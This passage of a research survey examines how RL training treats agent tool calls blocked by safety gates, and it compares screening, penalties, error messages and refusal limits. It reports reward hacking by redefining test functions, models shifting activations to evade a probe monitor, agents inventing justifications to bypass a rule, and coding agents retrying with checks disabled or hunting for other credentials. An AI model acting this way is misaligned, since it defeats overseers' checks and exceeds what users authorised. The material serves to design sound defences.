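Masking individual tokens and ending the rollout both had little effect. Xue and colleagues attribute the second result to credit assignment, because rollouts with void turns almost never succeed, so training on them also penalizes the sound reasoning in their early turns.

*Maco-RL* reports the opposite experience with malformed calls. Rollouts containing them had been earning high scores, so *Maco-RL* kept the calls in the update with zero reward. The two results are compatible. Rollouts with void turns already had negative advantages, but the resulting updates were too large and penalized the wrong text. The malformed calls in *Maco-RL* had positive advantages that needed to be reversed.

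In *SimpleTIR*, a model could also have avoided negative updates on failing attempts by ending a turn early, but the stable training and high scores suggest that this didn't become a serious problem. Perhaps void turns mostly occur when text generation has already broken down, which would make them hard to produce selectively. A forbidden tool call, by contrast, is a coherent action that an agent can easily choose.

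### Penalizing flagged rollouts or screening them out

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares penalizing rollouts in which a model cheats with removing them entirely, which it calls screening. A 4-billion-parameter model had to solve programming problems but could also pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a monitor. For each rollout it flagged, they either subtracted the full reward for a correct answer or screened the rollout out. They trained three runs for each combination of monitor and treatment.

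With a monitor that made no mistakes, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Under screening, the model kept redefining the test function, increasingly often, in ways that didn't count as cheating, such as when it also wrote a correct solution. Screening removed the cheating rollouts from the data but gave the model no reason to avoid similar behaviour.

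The gap was wider with monitors that made mistakes. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, none of the penalty runs learned to cheat, but one of the three screening runs did. When the monitor was another language model, two of the three screening runs learned to cheat. Across all monitors, cheating exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. In one of the failed screening runs, the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts, so the cheating it missed made up a large part of those left.

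Screening did less damage to the model's programming ability than the penalty did. When the monitors were equally accurate, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems, probably because a penalty on the whole rollout also discourages the good code in it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended this work with ten runs per setting. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setting, 40 per cent of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers that shifted its activations away from what the probe detected. Under screening, the models didn't learn to shift their activations, although some still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. Wong and colleagues recommend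 screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, but screening had no advantage when the judge was a language model.

Screening worked fairly well in these experiments because the flagged rollouts would otherwise have received high rewards, so removing them took away most of the incentive to cheat. In Composer's case, the discarded examples would have received low rewards, so discarding them took away the incentive to avoid producing them. A rollout with a blocked call can fall into either group, so discarding it can have either effect. The main argument for screening is also weaker for a gate that applies fixed rules to the text of a call, because an agent can't get past such a gate by changing its activations.

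## Returning an error message and letting the agent continue

A harness can also report the refusal to the agent, keep the blocked call in the record and let the rollout continue. The rollout then stays in the training batch, and the agent practises continuing after a refusal, which it can't do if the episode ends at the blocked call. But the final reward covers both the blocked call and everything the agent did after it.

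### How a refusal enters the rollout

The harness treats the refusal as an observation, like the output of a command that ran. Let hₜ be the whole context before turn t, uₜ the text and tool call that the agent writes, and oₜ what the harness returns. In notation close to that of Xu and colleagues, the next context is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (uₜ, oₜ)

where ⊕ means appending. If the gate blocks the call, oₜ is the refusal message. In a rollout with advantage A, the blocked turn and the one after it contribute

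A · [∇ log π_θ(uₜ | hₜ) + ∇ log π_θ(uₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)]

to the update. The loss mask removes any term for oₜ, so the message matters only as part of hₜ₊₁, the context in which the agent writes its next turn. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which describes the training of a 35-billion-parameter agent, likewise keeps tool outputs as context and excludes them from the loss. It also names recovery from tool errors as one reason to train a tool-using agent by reinforcement learning instead of relying on imitation of good examples.

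The agent can adapt within the rollout by reading the message. If it learns that the network is unavailable, it can switch to the copy of the library on disk. This changes no weights, and the next rollout starts without the message, so the agent is just as likely to request the download again. The weights change only after the final reward arrives, and that update affects both how likely the agent is to request the download and how it responds to a refusal.

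In the example with eight rollouts, three of the four agents that met a refusal went on to succeed. The text each of them wrote after the refusal has an advantage of +0.375, or +1.125 in total, while the fourth agent's has −0.625. The update therefore makes the agent better at recovering from refusals. But it also makes the agent more likely to trigger them, because the blocked call appears in all four rollouts and its advantages sum to +0.5.

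### Why blocked calls survive in successful rollouts

Even if that +0.5 is only noise that averages out over many rollouts, the outcome reward does little to discourage the call. An agent that recovers from nearly every refusal loses only a turn each time, which doesn't lower its reward unless the rollout reaches a limit.

Failed code shows a similar pattern. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls that failed in correctly answered rollouts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that rewarding only the answer teaches a model to treat such errors as acceptable.

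Shang and colleagues chose to filter the rollouts used in each update instead of penalising errors, because a penalty would need careful tuning, could lead to reward hacking and might discourage exploration early in training. For each problem, their system generates 32 rollouts and keeps 16. It keeps a random half of the failures and half of the successes, favouring successes with few failed calls and clean formatting. A success without any tool calls is treated as though half of its calls had failed, so the filter doesn't simply reward avoiding tools. With this filter, the share of failed calls kept falling, and the model became more accurate and wrote shorter responses than under ordinary GRPO.

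A designer could use the same filter to favour successes without blocked calls. Suppose 16 rollouts have the proportions of the running example. Ten succeed, six of them after a blocked call, and six fail, two of them after a blocked call. The trainer keeps five successes and three failures. If it always takes clean successes first, it keeps all four of those and one success with a blocked call. On average, one of the three failures also has a blocked call. The mean reward is still 0.625, but the net push on the call is now 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25.

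This filter is equally likely to keep a failed rollout whether or not it contains a blocked call, so the agent can't avoid a negative update by making one. Composer learned to avoid negative updates that way when Cursor discarded every example with an invalid call. One drawback of the filter is that it discards five of the six rollouts in which the agent accepted a refusal and still finished the task. Also, if every successful rollout contains a blocked call, the filter has no clean ones to select. Shang and colleagues tested it only on faulty code, so its effect on refused calls is an inference.

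### What to put in the message

The harness can return a refusal alone, a refusal with the rule that the call broke, or both of these with a suggested permitted call. *MENTOR* tests a shield that returns both the rule and a suggestion, and compares it with other guards on office workflows such as booking travel and installing software. It measures the share of tasks on which all five of an agent's attempts succeeded while complying with the manual. The experiments did not train the agents with reinforcement learning, so they show how existing models respond to the messages, but not what models would learn from them.

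On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51 per cent without a guard and 72 per cent with *MENTOR*. It scored 62 per cent with AgentSpec, a rule-based guard that blocked calls without suggesting an alternative, and 28 per cent with DynaGuard, a language model that explained its refusals. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message, because the guards also blocked different calls.

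An explanation is useful only if it is correct and the agent can act on it. DynaGuard did badly partly because its explanations were often wrong. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, for lacking a confirmation that the manual didn't require for that task. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it ran out of steps.

Agents can also stall after a bare refusal. In another task, a user asked for a business-class seat on a short flight, which the manual allowed only for an urgent business need. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. *MENTOR* suggested the same booking in economy class.

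Explaining a rule can also teach the agent what to claim to get around it, as this task shows. The booking tool's own rejection mentioned that business class required an urgent need, and agents without a guard often invented one. *MENTOR* checked such claims against the user's request, and it blocked the booking in the one run where an agent made up a need despite the suggestion. A designer should probably disclose an exception only if the gate can check it without relying on the agent's word.

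Error messages are less useful for models that don't follow them. The text feedback sometimes failed to help Llama 3.1, the weakest performer in most of the tests. Also changing the model's token probabilities, so that it was less able to write unsafe calls, raised its scores from roughly 5–20 per cent to 30–60 per cent.

During training, a helpful error message can reinforce the blocked call, just as a helpful fallback can. A designer can avoid this by putting the rule and the permitted route in the task instructions, so that the refusal adds no new information. *MENTOR* partly avoids the problem by also adding suggestions to the results of permitted calls while the task is unfinished, so an agent doesn't have to break a rule to get advice.

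### Giving up the call or repeating it

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) measured how seven models behave when a gate enforces a procedure. In each task, the agent must call simple arithmetic tools, and formal rules specify the correct order, arguments and number of calls. The models received no training in these experiments.

The gate has two modes. In block-and-warn mode, it blocks a violating call and returns a warning. If the agent's next call is identical, the gate treats it as a deliberate override and lets it run. Soft-block mode allows no override and ends the attempt after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score (the weighted percentage of rules the agent satisfied) and the percentage of tasks the agent answered correctly.

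| Model | Compliance, no gate | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct, no gate | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
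| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. They also raised the average share of correct answers from 65.5 to 67.4 per cent, but only two models improved and the other five did worse. In soft-block mode, every model answered fewer tasks correctly than without a gate.

Models rarely repeated a blocked call exactly. The gate intervened about 135,000 times in block-and-warn mode, and an identical call followed in 2.4 per cent of cases. The rate was highest, at 4.1 per cent, for rules about a call's arguments. But the researchers counted a model as having "listened" if it made any other call next, even a slightly changed version that the gate blocked again. Gemma-4-26B accounted for about 96,000 interventions, or more than 260 per attempt, so it kept breaking the rules. Warnings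 also made attempts longer, by about ten calls for Gemma-4-26B and six for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The low repetition rate might not last if a model were trained in block-and-warn mode. Whenever the forbidden call helped with the task, an agent that repeated it would get more reward than one that gave up, so training would probably reinforce repetition. A training environment should therefore not let a refused call through just because the agent repeats it.

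Elkoussy and Perez also trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO, but they describe no gate in the training loop. Half of the reward came from the compliance score of the finished rollout, a quarter from the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference sequence of calls. On the full benchmark, compliance rose from 56.2 to 77.5 per cent and correct answers from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On a separate test with unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23.1 to 61.5 per cent. A model can evidently learn procedural rules from a reward on the finished rollout, without refusals during the rollout. Whether such refusals would have helped or hindered learning remains untested.

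### How coding agents respond in use

Companies that sell coding agents already return refusals as observations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks risky actions before Claude runs them. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns a tool result instructing Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude then usually finds a safer way or asks the user for permission. At one customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal.

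Cursor also returns an explanation, and reports that its agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. Users were interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. These accounts come from the companies themselves and concern agents in use, not in training. Anthropic does not report how often Claude accepts a refusal or how often it tries another version of the same action.

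Anthropic describes several incidents in which an agent's persistence after an ordinary failure went wrong. After an authentication error, an agent searched for other credentials instead of asking for permission. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, an agent retried it with the check turned off. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site, but the classifier blocked the attempt and the harness asked the user what to do. Anthropic attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized.

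Training on coding tasks rewards something close to this kind of persistence. Shang and colleagues describe a rollout in which a call to a mathematics library failed, and the model read the error, found a simpler approach and reached the correct answer. They also found that the model was often uncertain about what to write just after a tool response, while the code in its tool calls was mostly predictable. This suggests that the model samples varied responses to an error message, giving training a range of behaviour to select from.

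Errors are also likely to be much more common than refusals. If one call in ten fails and one in a thousand is refused, the agent practises on 100 errors for every refusal. The habits it learns from errors will probably carry over to refusals unless the message clearly distinguishes the two and the reward supports treating them differently.

### What the reward favours after a refusal

An agent that learns the gate's rule stops making requests that the gate would refuse. The outcome reward encourages this only weakly, because a refused request just wastes a turn, so a designer may need to add a penalty or a tighter limit on turns. The agent must also be able to predict refusals from what it can see, which it can't do if the gate applies the rule inconsistently.

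The outcome reward does more to teach a permitted route, provided that the task has one and the gate blocks every version of the forbidden action. If a task has no permitted solution, every rollout fails and the group provides no signal, so the agent never learns to stop and report that it can't proceed. A designer could include some impossible tasks and reward accurate reports, but the agent might then also learn to give up on difficult tasks.

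If the agent loses little when a call is refused, it may get into the habit of trying calls to see whether the gate allows them. If the gate misses one forbidden call in ten and each attempt uses one turn, trying is worthwhile whenever a call that gets through is worth more than ten turns. Even with a perfect gate, the agent might find it easier to rely on refusals than to work out which actions are allowed. Such an agent depends on the gate, much as the shielded Snake agents did, and could do harm wherever the gate is missing.

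The agent may also learn to look for an action that has the forbidden effect but isn't covered by the rule. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish this from a permitted route, because in both cases the agent changes its approach after a refusal and succeeds. Suppose an agent responds to a refusal by taking the permitted route 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts. In the other 10 per cent, it uses an equivalent action the rule doesn't cover and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635. The permitted route therefore has an average advantage of −0.035 and the equivalent action has +0.315, so training shifts the agent away from the response the designer wants.

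A block penalty can't correct this, because the gate doesn't detect the equivalent action. Making the forbidden effect impossible in the sandbox is more reliable. If the training machine has no internet connection, every attempt to download the library fails, however the agent words it, and only the permitted route earns a reward. An instruction not to work around the refusal may influence a model that already tends to follow instructions, but further training will weaken its effect if ignoring it earns more reward.

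### Penalizing or limiting repeated refusals

A designer may want to let the agent make an honest mistake but discourage it from persisting. One way is to penalize only repeated refusals:

R′ = R − p · max(0, b − 1)

Here b is the number of blocked calls in the rollout. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* applies a related penalty to search agents, deducting a small amount for each query or page request repeated within a recent window, up to a maximum per rollout.

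In the variant of the running example where the failed agent requests the download five times, a penalty of 0.1 per repeat lowers its reward to −0.4 and the group mean to 0.575. The net push on the four repeats goes from −2.5 to −3.9. But the push on the first request in each rollout is still positive, at 3 × 0.425 − 0.975 = +0.3, compared with +0.5 before, so the agent learns to request the download once and then stop. To discourage the first request as well, the penalty would have to apply to it and exceed the break-even value.

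A limit on refusals can have a similar effect. Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. A training environment could end the rollout at the same point, giving the agent several chances to recover before it lost the task reward. The session limit matters because a single permitted call resets the consecutive count.

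Fewer rollouts also end by mistake under a limit than when the first refusal ends the rollout. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, a rollout of 3,000 harmless calls would get 12 mistaken refusals on average. If the mistakes were independent, stopping at the first refusal would let only about six such rollouts in a million finish, while a limit of twenty would stop only about 2 per cent of them. But mistakes are likely to cluster, because an agent that needs a wrongly blocked command will often try variations of it, so the limit of three in a row could stop more rollouts than that.

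Counting refusals is safer than looking for calls that seem repetitive. Shang and colleagues filtered out successful rollouts with repeated text, which hurt the model's reasoning scores. The filter often caught useful behaviour, such as the model making two similar calls with different inputs to check a result. A gate already records each refusal and the rule behind it, so a designer can limit refusals under each rule without penalizing an agent that checks its work.
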